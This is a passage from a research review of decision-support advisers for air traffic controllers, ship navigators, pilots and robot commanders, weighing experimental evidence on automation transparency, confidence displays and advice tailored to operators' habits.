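Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity rises if people accept more right advice or less wrong advice. In this experiment it rose from 1.81 to 2.15, mainly because participants accepted more right advice rather than because they caught more errors. A separate measure of bias also showed a shift towards agreeing with the program.

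Participants rated their trust below the middle of the scale with both displays, yet they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. A designer can't assume that operators who say they distrust a system will check its advice carefully.

The students had chosen correctly in 82 to 84 per cent of 20 practice missions without advice, so the simpler display may not have made them more accurate, though it saved them a couple of seconds. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison, because each of its 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Recommendations raised the students' accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent, although the program alone was right only 82.5 per cent of the time.

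But the recommendations also reduced participants' ability to tell whether the displayed information was accurate, from 94 to 93 per cent. The difference is tiny, but it is consistent with the concern that people examine the evidence less closely once a program has suggested an answer. Gegoff and colleagues also found that extra information improved accuracy significantly only when it came with a recommendation. This is weak evidence that the information helped more with a recommendation, because its effect did not differ significantly between missions with and without recommendations.

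The same experiment complicates the finding that transparency saves time, because participants were fastest with no extra information. They took 14.2 seconds to reach a correct decision without it, 19.9 seconds with a graph of the program's final scores, and 15.7 seconds when the graph also showed how the program had calculated them. Part of the delay may have arisen because participants who saw a graph also had to report whether it was accurate.

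### Reliability, time pressure and risk

Operators have less reason to check an adviser that is usually right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested this with 193 participants. Half used a program that was right 65 per cent of the time, and half used one that was right 90 per cent. Within each half, some saw only the final scores and others saw the full calculation.

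Participants who saw only the final scores used correct advice less when it came from the less reliable program. Those who saw the full calculation used correct advice about equally well from either program. Evidently they could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the program's record. They were also faster, taking 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0 for the other group, and reported a lower workload. They did not report more trust, which depended on the program's reliability.

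Participants who saw the full calculation rejected 76 per cent of wrong advice from the less reliable program but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked at the calculation less carefully when the program was usually right. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the two-sided p-value for the difference is about .04 and the more reliable program gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions. Participants who saw only the final scores rejected about as much of the more reliable program's wrong advice (67 per cent), so the full calculation neither improved detection nor clearly made it worse.

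A machine-learning adviser in a control room would presumably have to be right much more than 90 per cent of the time. Its operators would then have even less reason to check each piece of advice, and far less practice at finding mistakes.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and increased workload. The more transparent display improved accuracy, but not enough to offset the harm done by time pressure. Even 12 seconds is long compared with the main MUFASA experiment, where controllers answered in about five seconds.

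People may check advice more when the stakes are higher. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied how much money a wrong choice would cost, and let participants pay to check the advice with a calculator. When more money was at risk, participants checked more often and rejected more wrong advice, but their workload was higher. Greater transparency made them check less and did not make them more accurate.

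Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time without reducing accuracy. That is fair for this task, where each mistake cost a little money. In a control room, a rare mistake can be catastrophic, so a display that discourages independent checks needs stronger evidence that operators miss nothing as a result.

The effect of risk is also uncertain. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used a similar penalty with 73 students and found that it changed neither their accuracy nor how often they asked for more information.

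### Letting people ask for more

Tatasciore and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether participants would do better if they could choose when to see the full calculation. This option resembles the "Why?" button that Fennedy's controllers asked for. Participants might study information more carefully when they have requested it.

Across two experiments, students opened the full calculation on 41 per cent of missions, even though doing so took no extra time. Of the 161 students, 33 never opened it. In the first experiment, students sensibly opened it mostly for missions they had rated as harder. Yet being able to choose the display did not make them more accurate than a fixed display of either kind. This comparison is hard to interpret because the fixed transparent display did not clearly improve sensitivity over the simpler one in these two experiments either.

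Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled six of the laboratory's experiments. On average, the more transparent display led participants to accept correct advice more often, decide faster, report less workload and trust the program more. It did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often, and it increased their bias towards agreeing.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, a 2025 paper from the same programme, the software prompted participants to take their time and check the display whenever their trust seemed misplaced, but the prompts did not make them more accurate.

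The way errors appeared on the display may explain much of this. The graph accurately showed the program's calculation, unlike an explanation that is only plausible, so a careful reader could find every error in it. But a hazard that the program overlooked appeared only as a missing symbol, and the participant had to look at the map to know that the symbol should be there. The program couldn't highlight the omission because it hadn't detected the hazard. The green outlines made the program's answer easier to read whether it was right or wrong.

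MAHALO's target separation has the same weakness, because the figure would still look acceptable if the adviser's calculation had left out a third aircraft. A solution space diagram drawn directly from radar data would be a better safeguard, since it would also show traffic that the calculation had left out.

### Telling operators how confident the adviser is

An adviser can also show how likely its advice is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave about half of their participants this information. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90 per cent of the time and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60 per cent of the time, and participants knew these figures.

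The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, time, workload or trust, but participants did use them. They rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice when the program was somewhat confident but only 64 per cent when it was highly confident, and they accepted more right advice when it was highly confident. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Based on the published averages, participants were right in about 88 per cent of missions where the program was highly confident, slightly less than the 90 per cent they would have got by accepting all the advice.

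Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots received advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the system's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. Even the vehicle program's least confident advice was right 60 per cent of the time, so participants had to examine each case. A confidence label is most useful when it identifies advice that the operator should nearly always ignore, but a well-designed adviser would probably not offer such advice.

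### Collision avoidance at sea

Ships on crossing courses follow much the same right-of-way rule as aircraft. The ship that gives way should pass behind the other, usually by turning right. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, taught this to 72 students and had them steer a simulated ship through 40 encounters. A program called Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of the encounters, and four of those recommendations were in the wrong direction.

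The students were poor at telling right advice from wrong. They followed 72 per cent of the right recommendations to turn and 68 per cent of the wrong ones. If they chose the correct direction whenever they rejected wrong advice, they were right in about 67 per cent of these encounters, whereas following every recommendation would have made them right in 87.5 per cent. Unlike the people in the vehicle experiments, whose judgement improved on the advice, the students mostly made the results worse by departing from it. A design that raised acceptance would have improved their results.

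Pharmer and colleagues believe that telling students how the program worked raised acceptance. Students in this experiment knew that Caskade took the right-of-way rules into account, whereas the version used in an earlier experiment did not. The paper reports that acceptance of correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, rose from 48 to 61 per cent. But its introduction gives the earlier figure as 63 per cent, in which case there was no rise. The program and the scoring had also changed between the experiments, so even a real increase might not be due to the explanation. The paper also contradicts itself on safety, first reporting an improvement over the earlier experiment and later concluding that there was none.

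A second experiment, with 56 students, tested a confidence figure beside each recommendation. Caskade now recommended the wrong direction in eight of the 32 encounters that called for a turn. The figure had no significant effect on acceptance, safety or trust.

The confidence figures may have been the problem. The display gave a confidence of 65 to 69 per cent in the hardest encounters, where the program was right about 59 per cent of the time, and 75 to 80 per cent in the easiest, where it was always right. Students would have seen only a modest difference in confidence, although reliability differed by about 41 percentage points. The students as a whole already followed the advice less often in harder encounters (64 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent in the easiest), so a rough indication of difficulty added little to what they knew.

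### Professionals in control rooms and cockpits

Students who make the same kind of choice a hundred times differ from professionals in many ways. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, studies of experts in more realistic simulations have generally found that transparency improves performance. They cite Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) on nuclear power plant control and a 2024 ship navigation experiment led by Koen van de Merwe.

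These results do not establish how experts respond to wrong advice, because experts in such studies are often supervising automation that acts by itself, as in the TAPAS runs where the conflict tool malfunctioned and controllers took over. A plant operator who sees what the automation is doing may notice sooner that they need to intervene. Deciding whether a recommended action is the best one is a different task, and an operator could be good at one and poor at the other.

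Transparency in a nuclear plant can also cause problems that don't arise in laboratory tasks. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, citing Skraaning and Jamieson, note that designers can readily make the automation of a single component transparent, but that doing so across a whole plant can change who does what and how the crew works together, with unintended effects. A result for one pump controller may therefore not hold for a system that coordinates hundreds of components.

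In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 United States Army aviators perform several simulated tasks at once. When software estimated that the pilots were overloaded, it either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically. Displaying the automation's state and reasons increased the pilots' workload without significantly increasing their trust, and they understood the situation better with the less informative display. Their trust depended more on whether they could choose when to hand over a task.

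The software was sharing out work rather than recommending decisions, so the experiment does not directly contradict the vehicle results. The difference makes sense because the extra graph in the vehicle task did arithmetic that participants would otherwise have done themselves, while the Army display gave busy pilots information about the automation in addition to what they needed for their own tasks. Transparency is more likely to reduce workload when it replaces some of the operator's work than when it adds something else to monitor.

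Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the extra information by default and showing it selectively or on request. That would keep the workload down, but the vehicle experiments suggest that some operators would never ask for it.

### Why the reviews disagree

The broader reviews range from encouraging to inconclusive:

- Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five studies. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of them further information made it worse.
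- Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. They found a promising trend without added workload when people respond to proposals or supervise automation, though results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display integrated the information.
- Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combined results statistically. Pharmer and colleagues report that they found more accurate performance and greater dependence on automation, but describe the gain in accuracy as large in one place and as small to medium in another.
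- Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

Transparency could still have an effect despite Rajabiyazdi's result, because the average is uncertain when experiments give widely different results. Two invented sets of experiments illustrate this, each with an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. If ten experiments vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.73, so the true average could be zero. If six experiments vary by only 0.2, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.51. The vehicle experiments are more like the smaller set, because one laboratory ran them all with nearly the same task. Their pooled average is therefore more precise, but it applies to a much narrower range of situations.

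The experiments vary so much partly because "transparency" can mean raw data, a calculation, a prediction, a confidence figure or instructions given beforehand. In the research on ships and uncrewed vehicles, displaying the calculation helped, but displaying confidence figures did not, so an average across all these types of transparency doesn't measure the effect of any particular display.

The adviser's reliability matters too. Suppose that a display makes people accept 5 percentage points more of both right and wrong advice in a task with two options. The change in accuracy is

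5r − 5(1 − r) = 5(2r − 1)

Accuracy rises by 4 points when the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, by 1.5 points when it is right 65 per cent of the time, and not at all when it is right 50 per cent of the time. Three experiments could therefore find a clear benefit, a small benefit and no benefit, even though the display changed people's behaviour in the same way each time. Researchers need to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately to distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to accept any advice.

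Even then, transparency can do harm in some cases when its average effect is good. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite an experiment in the same line of research, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in which greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and reduced their overall sensitivity. Designers of safety-critical systems should care more about such cases than about the average, because accepting a wrong advisory usually does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

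### Familiar advice that is wrong

Westin's warning that familiar-looking behaviour can hide poor performance applies most strongly when the advice is sometimes wrong. If conformance makes people accept advice regardless of its quality, more operators will behave like the trusting one in the first table.

Familiarity probably affects acceptance independently of reliability. In the main MUFASA experiment, all the advisories worked, yet controllers accepted more of those that matched their own solutions. Pharmer's students likewise followed advice more often when it fitted the rule they had learned, to turn right and pass behind, than when it went against it. The table shows how often they followed each kind of advice.

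| Recommendations | Fitted the rule | Went against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, right advice | 82% | 61% |
| Second experiment, all advice | 82.1% | 69.6% |
| Second experiment, wrong advice | 53.8% | 45.9% |

In the first row, every recommendation was right, but students followed the familiar kind 21 percentage points more often. Following the rule earned them points, so they had some reason to do this. But Caskade's recommendations already accounted for the rule, so a student who rejected a left turn for breaking it was counting the rule twice.

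The last row is the closest evidence on whether people accept familiar advice too readily when it is wrong. Students followed wrong advice 8 percentage points more often when it fitted the rule. The difference is in the direction Westin warned of, but it is only about one standard error if the two rates are independent, and Pharmer and colleagues do not report a test of it.

Oddly, following the wrong advice in this experiment appears to have been much safer than rejecting it. Students who followed it passed the other ship at a distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. Either the paper has swapped the two rows of distances, or the "wrong" recommendations were wrong for reasons other than safety. In the second case, the results provide little evidence about dangerous advice.

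The ship experiments also tested a rule that everyone had just learned rather than a personal habit. Controllers might examine advice based on a textbook rule more critically than advice that matches a plan they have already formed, or they might trust the textbook rule more because their profession endorses it.

It is less clear whether familiarity raises trust as well as acceptance. Pharmer's students rated their trust only once, at the end, so their trust in familiar and unfamiliar recommendations can't be compared. Students who trusted Caskade more followed it more, but in the first experiment the correlation was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in acceptance. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024), which found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation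 and how much they depended on it. People may accept a familiar advisory because it saves effort or because they were about to do the same thing anyway, without trusting the adviser more.

None of these experiments gave operators wrong advice that matched their own recorded habits. Researchers could test such advice with MUFASA's method. They would first record how each controller resolves the right-angle crossing, then add a third aircraft that makes a right turn by aircraft A unsafe, and have the adviser recommend that turn. The advice would be equally wrong for all controllers but familiar only to those who usually turn A right. If they accepted it more often than controllers who usually turn A left, familiarity would be the likely reason.

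Such an experiment would need many controllers. If the adviser were right 90 per cent of the time and each controller received 40 advisories, only four would be wrong, perhaps two with familiar errors and two with unfamiliar ones. Thirty controllers would provide 60 responses to each kind of error. If they rejected 60 per cent of the familiar errors and 75 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, the difference would be less than two standard errors, so the experiment could easily miss an effect large enough to matter for safety. Most of the air traffic experiments had fewer than 30 participants.

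## Choosing how much to match and how much to explain

An adviser that always follows the operator's habits misses better solutions, but it has a lot to explain if it ignores those habits. Researchers have proposed three ways to balance these problems. The adviser could choose solutions that are partly familiar and partly efficient. It could give the operator only the facts needed to make an unexpected solution look sensible. Or it could start with familiar advice and change it as trust grows. Researchers have tested only the first approach with air traffic controllers.

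### Scoring advice for familiarity and efficiency

The simplest method gives every candidate solution two scores between 0 and 1. C measures how closely the solution matches the operator's habit, and O measures how efficient it is. The adviser recommends the candidate with the highest value of

λC + (1 − λ)O

where λ is the weight on familiarity. The table shows three candidates with invented scores.

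| Candidate | C | O | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.70 | **0.88** |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.79 | **0.78** | 0.76 |
| Efficient | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.84** | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The middle candidate has the highest weighted sum when λ is between about 0.27 and 0.62, because it gives up a quarter of the familiarity and recovers two-thirds of the lost efficiency. If its efficiency score were 0.55 instead of 0.8, it would not rank first at any value of λ, even though a controller might consider it a reasonable compromise. A weighted sum can therefore switch directly from the habitual solution to the efficient one as λ changes.

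Guleria used a version of this method in which the lowest score wins. The software starts with the solution that a model of controllers' behaviour predicts, then varies each part of it, for instance by trying headings up to 70 degrees either side in steps of 10. It discards candidates that leave the aircraft in conflict and gives each of the others the score

(1 − α) × travel time + α × (travel time − travel time of the predicted solution)

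Setting α to 0 is meant to give the optimal advisory, and setting it to 0.5 a balanced one. But the formula as printed gives the fastest candidate for every value of α, because its two parts always add up to the candidate's full travel time minus a constant.

Guleria may have intended the second part to use the absolute difference, but this would not produce a compromise either. Suppose the predicted solution takes 20 minutes. At α = 0.5, a candidate that takes 18 minutes would score 9 + 1 = 10, and one that takes 19 would score 9.5 + 0.5 = 10. Every candidate faster than the predicted solution would tie. Guleria describes the balanced advisories as falling between the other two in travel time, so the software must have used another rule to pick them.

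Travel time is also a poor measure of conformance. In the right-angle crossing from the worked example, aircraft A's travel time is the same whether it turns 15 degrees left or right. A controller who always passes behind would find the left turn unfamiliar, but the formula would score it as a perfect match.

### How controllers ranked the three kinds of advice

Six controllers each ranked a conformal, a balanced and an optimal solution to the same 20 conflicts between two aircraft. None of them had supplied the data for Guleria's two personal models. Recording errors for one controller reduced the total from 120 rankings to 114.

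| | Conformal | Balanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 70 | 18 | 26 |
| Ranked second | 24 | 62 | 28 |
| Ranked third | 10 | 34 | 61 |
| Average rank | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

(The published counts are slightly off, since each column should add up to 114.)

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, co-written by Guleria, describes balanced advice as a close second to conformal advice. The thesis's figures do not support this. Controllers often ranked the balanced solution second, but they ranked it first less often than either the conformal or the optimal solution, and its average rank was much closer to the optimal solution's than to the conformal solution's.

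Preferences also varied between controllers, which the totals do not show. Four of the six preferred the conformal solution in most conflicts, but one strongly preferred the optimal solution, and another never ranked the balanced one first. A single value of λ would not suit them all. Guleria reports that the pattern in the rankings is highly significant (p < .001), but the test treats 114 rankings from six people as if they were independent.

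Controllers disliked the optimal solutions because these left a narrow separation and little room for uncertainty. They were objecting to the software's definition of "optimal", which was the shortest travel time that kept the aircraft legally separated. In the right-angle crossing, this would mean a 10.1-degree turn that leaves the aircraft almost exactly 5 miles apart. An efficient solution that aimed for 7 miles might have ranked much higher, so controllers probably care less about familiarity than the experiment suggests.

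The display may have influenced the rankings too. The optimal solution was always labelled "Resolution 1" and shown in red, while the conformal one was always labelled "Resolution 3" and shown in green. After a few conflicts, a controller could have learned which colour left more room. Red may also have put some controllers off.

Rankings do not show what controllers would accept. An adviser in service would probably show one solution, and a controller might happily accept a balanced advisory that they had ranked second to a conformal one. The controllers in this experiment also had no other traffic to manage and reported low workload, so they had time to be particular.

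### Meeting expectations or correcting them

Weighted balancing leaves out transparency. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) includes it in MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), a planning method for robots working with people. The robot has a model of its task, which covers the surroundings, the goal, and what each action requires and costs. The human has a different model of the same task and expects the robot to follow the plan that looks best in that model. The robot can follow that plan, or it can correct the human's model until a better plan looks best to the human too.

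MEGA chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E that minimise

|E| + α × |C(π, Mᴿ) − C*|

Here |E| is the number of corrections, C(π, Mᴿ) is the cost of the plan in the robot's model Mᴿ, and C* is the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one in the human's corrected model. When α is zero, the robot picks the plan that needs the least explaining. When α is high enough, it picks its own best plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

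The program searches through possible versions of the human's model:

1. It starts with the human's present model and no corrections.
2. It finds the best plan in that model and calculates the score. A plan that the robot cannot carry out counts as infinitely expensive.
3. If the plan costs more than the robot's own best plan, the program creates new models that each contain one more correction. A correction either adds a fact that the human lacks or removes a false belief.
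4. It repeats the process, always taking the model with the fewest corrections next.
5. It stops when the best plan in the human's corrected model is also a best plan for the robot, then returns the plan with the lowest score so far.

The program can stop there because any model it has not examined needs at least as many corrections and cannot lead to a more efficient plan. Changing α affects only the scores, so one search is enough to compare the results for different values.

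### A worked case

In a demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot has to photograph part of a collapsed building while a human commander follows its progress on an old map. The commander expects the robot to use a corridor that is now blocked. The robot can instead go through two openings where walls have fallen, or clear rubble from another passage.

Suppose the route through the openings costs 6 and clearing the rubble costs 10. The commander knows about the rubble but not about the blockage or the openings, and thinks the corridor would cost 5. Three missing facts make eight possible models, which the table groups by the plan the commander would expect.

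| Facts the robot reveals | Plan the commander would expect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use the corridor | Infinite |
| One or both openings, but not the blockage | Use the corridor | Infinite |
| The blockage | Clear the rubble | 1 + 4α |
| The blockage and one opening | Clear the rubble | 2 + 4α |
| All three | Use the openings | 3 |

The robot therefore compares 1 + 4α with 3. If α is below 0.5, it reports the blockage and clears the rubble. If α is above 0.5, it reports all three facts and uses the openings. Here, even the plan that needs the least explaining needs one correction, because the plan the commander first expected is impossible. A method that only tried to match expectations could not have supplied that correction.

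With a low α, the robot never mentions the openings, so the commander is left with an outdated map and might later send a rescue team the long way round. Chakraborti and colleagues see this omission as a way to avoid overloading a busy commander. An equivalent adviser in air traffic control would detect that the controller has overlooked aircraft C, recommend a turn that looks best with or without C, and not mention C. MEGA penalises every correction, so a safety-critical adviser would need a separate rule to always report certain facts, even when its advice does not depend on them.

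Searching through models is also slow. Chakraborti and colleagues timed the program on six planning problems. When the two models differed in two places, the search took 1 to 45 seconds. With ten differences, it took 53 seconds to 93 minutes, because ten differences allow 1,024 combinations of corrections and each combination is a new planning problem. Faster computers would help, but the search could still take too long when a conflict is five minutes away.

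*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on this line of research, describes the original search as an approximation. A model can contain several equally good plans, and the search does not check them all, so it may return a longer explanation than necessary.

### How people responded

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the approach with 27 people who played the commander. Participants saw 12 maps, each showing a robot's plan, and had to decide whether the plan was the best one or just workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation.

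| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the human expected | None | 16 |

Matching expectations completely nearly tripled the cost of the plan. The balanced plans cost about 55 per cent more than the robot's best plans, but their explanations were shorter, with fewer than half as many corrections. Participants still asked for explanations about as often with balanced plans as with the robot's best plans, because neither looked best on the commander's map.

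Participants asked for an explanation less often when the plan matched their map, but they still asked for one about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution by deducting 400 points for approving an impossible plan. The exact rates are uncertain because 27 people with 12 maps each could have made at most 324 judgements, but the paper counts 447.

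A companion paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), reports that participants who asked for an explanation usually then judged the plan correctly. Most found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But everyone had access to explanations, so the study cannot show that the explanations caused the increase. Despite the threatened penalty, none of the plans was actually impossible. Like the MUFASA and MAHALO experiments, the study therefore cannot show whether explanations would have helped people catch a bad plan.

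In another experiment in the same paper, 22 people took the robot's role and explained plans to a teammate with a different map. Those free to say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. Those asked to be brief mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that justified the plan, which is what MEGA is designed to produce. So a short explanation seems natural when communication is limited, but people do not necessarily consider it the best one when there is time for a full explanation.

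People also differed in how often they asked for explanations of plans that looked wrong to them. They seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning a suitable value of α for each person. The amount of explanation, like the advice, could then be personalized.

### What MEGA assumes about the operator

MEGA assumes that the agent knows exactly what the human believes. This is plausible in a game where the human has only one map. An adviser in a control room could know what was on the controller's screen, but not what the controller had noticed, which changes from minute to minute. If the adviser wrongly assumed that the controller had seen aircraft C, it would not mention the aircraft, the one thing the controller needed to know about.

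The method also assumes that the human can find the best plan as reliably as the computer can. Some participants requested explanations for plans that were already the best on their maps, which suggests otherwise. Some of them may not have recognized that those plans were the best.

MEGA is better suited to disagreements about facts than to differences in habit. If a controller wants to turn A right only because they have overlooked C, pointing out C is enough to make a left turn look better. If the controller knows about C and turns A right out of habit, they have no mistaken belief to correct. The designer would have to express the habit as a difference in goals or costs, and the controller might reasonably reject corrections to those.

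Nothing in the formula represents the time available. Three corrections count the same whether the operator has ten seconds or an hour, and an easy correction counts as much as a difficult one. Sreedharan and colleagues give a more general formula:

α × cost of the plan + β × cost of the explanation + γ × remaining surprise

The cost of the explanation should ideally include how hard it is for the person to understand. The last term lets the agent leave the plan partly unexpected if the cost of a full explanation is too high. A designer could set β low for someone planning traffic a day ahead and high for a controller with a conflict two minutes away. This is consistent with the guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION, in which Cocchioni and colleagues recommend transparency for tasks without tight time limits.

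When time is short, a high β pushes the adviser towards familiar advice with little explanation. That is also when the controller is least able to notice an error that they share with the adviser.

The book also suggests two approaches for when the human's model is unknown. Developers could ask many people whether a plan makes sense after they receive certain facts, then train a program to predict the answer for a new user. Or the system could assume that the user has a simplified version of its own model, wait for a question such as "Why not turn right?", and then reveal only the facts that rule out a right turn. The second approach seems more practical for controllers, because the question identifies the alternative the controller has in mind. It also resembles the contrastive explanations that Fennedy and colleagues recommend.

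For air traffic control, Cocchioni and colleagues similarly propose that the adviser should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain why its solution is better when it goes against those preferences. This requires a model of the controller even when the advice is not personalised, because the adviser has to predict when its advice will surprise them. MAHALO did not test such an adviser. Its displays showed the same kinds of information whether or not the advice matched the controller's habits.

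### Starting with familiar advice and changing it

Westin and colleagues suggest changing the mix over time. They describe a paradox in which controllers may not trust an adviser until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. Familiar advice could give them a reason to start. As use and trust increase, the adviser would gradually depart from their habits and act more like a trainer, leading them towards better solutions.

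Chakraborti and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which a software update lets a robot make complex new manoeuvres. The robot introduces only a few of them and otherwise behaves as before, to avoid alarming its user by using them all at once.

Westin and colleagues call their proposal hypothetical, and it seems to still be so. Guleria leaves feedback-based adjustment of the balance for future research. The survey describes the idea as promising but includes no experiment that tried it. The evidence it cites comes from other fields, where users became more satisfied with information systems the longer they used them. This does not show that users would keep accepting a system whose advice was changing.

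One practical difficulty with the weighted formula is that a gradual change in λ can produce sudden changes in the advice. Suppose a designer lowers λ steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 over a year. With the three candidates in the first table, the advice stays the same for almost four months, switches to the middle solution when λ falls below 0.62, and switches again about seven months later when λ falls below 0.27. More candidates would make the steps smaller, but some changes, such as turning left instead of right, would still be abrupt.

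The adviser also needs a way to detect growing trust. A rising acceptance rate is the easiest signal, but it can equally mean that the controller has stopped checking the advice. An adviser that departs further from a controller's habits as acceptance rises could therefore give its most unfamiliar advice to controllers who rarely check it.

A more basic problem is that familiar advice earns the controller's trust by agreeing with them. While the adviser repeats what the controller would have done, they learn little about whether its advice is good when it disagrees, which they will need to know later. A controller who has accepted familiar turns for six months may accept an unfamiliar one out of habit.

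This is a strong reason to tell operators what the adviser is doing. In the MUFASA experiments, the researchers did not tell controllers that they were varying conformance, because knowing this could have affected the results. An employer does not have that reason for withholding the information, and the controller, who remains responsible for the traffic, needs to know whether an unusual proposal results from something unusual about the conflict or from a new software setting. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that systems which model people's beliefs can manipulate them, and that people are less guarded when they do not realise a tool is modelling them. The survey similarly warns developers against making advisers too "persuasive".

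Telling controllers that the adviser is copying them might weaken the effect, because they may give less weight to its agreement. But their trust would be better founded. The adviser could announce each change in its settings, mark the advisories that depart from the controller's habits and give a reason for each. Controllers could also decide when to move to the next stage.

To test the proposal, researchers would need to follow two groups for several months. One would start with familiar advice that gradually changed, and the other would receive efficient advice with explanations from the first day. At the end, both groups would receive the same efficient advice with a few errors in it. If the first group accepted more of the good advice and no more of the bad, gradual change would have worked better.

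### Handovers and adjustable settings

Advice tailored to one controller may also cause problems for others. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that it may work against the standard procedures of air traffic control, where a controller who takes over traffic must understand what the previous one was doing and why.

Suppose one controller, who prefers to route aircraft ahead of crossing traffic, turns aircraft A 15 degrees left in the right-angle crossing. Five minutes later, a colleague who always routes them behind takes over. The two aircraft will keep converging for almost another minute, whereas after a right turn they would already have been moving apart. If the adviser switches to the second controller's habits at the handover, it may recommend undoing the turn halfway through. An adviser with personal models would at least have to stick to plans already under way, whoever was in charge.

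One answer to the objection is that controllers already have different styles and still manage to hand over traffic to one another. A personal adviser would mostly preserve these differences, though it could also entrench them. An adviser that gave everyone the same solution might instead bring their methods closer together.

Only some parts of the advice need to be personalised. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend personalising target separation, which fits MAHALO's finding that controllers responded better to optimal advice near their usual separation. They also suggest a hybrid adviser with "tuneable parameters", in which one shared method finds the solutions and each controller adjusts a few settings.

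In Guleria's thesis, the controllers' average separations ranged from 7.7 to 9.6 miles, which correspond to turns of 15.6 and 19.5 degrees in the right-angle crossing. If the shared method always sends A behind B, a difference of about four degrees is unlikely to confuse the next controller. A colleague most needs to predict which aircraft turns and the order in which they pass, and both would stay standard.

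Adjustable settings also need much less data than personal models. MAHALO's 36 recorded solutions per controller were too few to train a model, but they are enough to estimate an average. If a controller's separations have a standard deviation of 2.4 miles, as they did for Guleria's controller A, 36 solutions would estimate the average to within about 0.8 miles. Regulators would also have an easier job, because a developer could test one algorithm across all permitted separations, say from 6 to 10 miles, instead of producing separate evidence for a hundred models. And because controllers can see and change the setting themselves, the system doesn't adapt to them without their knowledge.

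But separation may not be what a particular controller cares about most. Cocchioni and colleagues note that the choice of aircraft matters to only some controllers, and say that personal settings should follow what each operator cares about and does consistently. In the MUFASA follow-up, for example, 11 of the 14 participants were consistent in whether they sent an aircraft ahead or behind. If a controller mainly wants aircraft to pass behind, adjusting the separation will do little to make an "ahead" solution acceptable. The settings that are safest to personalise may therefore increase acceptance least.

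Cocchioni and colleagues think uniform systems suit standard procedures, while personalised ones make more sense in time-critical and safety-critical situations. Their reason is that the best solution in those situations is a matter of judgement and depends on how well the operator copes. This is debatable, because standard techniques matter most when something goes wrong. The instructors who graded Project Bluebird's agents wanted aircraft to stay apart even if no further instruction reached them, and a controller's personal preference should not override that.

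Controllers may not be able to choose some settings themselves. Controllers told Guleria that neighbouring sectors and handover practices affect how they resolve conflicts. If the next sector requires 10 miles between arriving aircraft, an adviser should aim for 10 miles, even if the controller would be comfortable with 7.

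## Supporting a pilot's own reasoning instead of recommending

Every system described so far recommends an action, which its designers then have to make familiar or explain. A system can avoid both problems by instead showing operators the limits of the situation and the consequences of their options, and leaving them to work out what to do. Airline pilots who used such a system overlooked a problem with the obvious choice somewhat less often than pilots who received recommendations, but more often than pilots who had a plain table of facts.

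### Four versions of a diversion assistant

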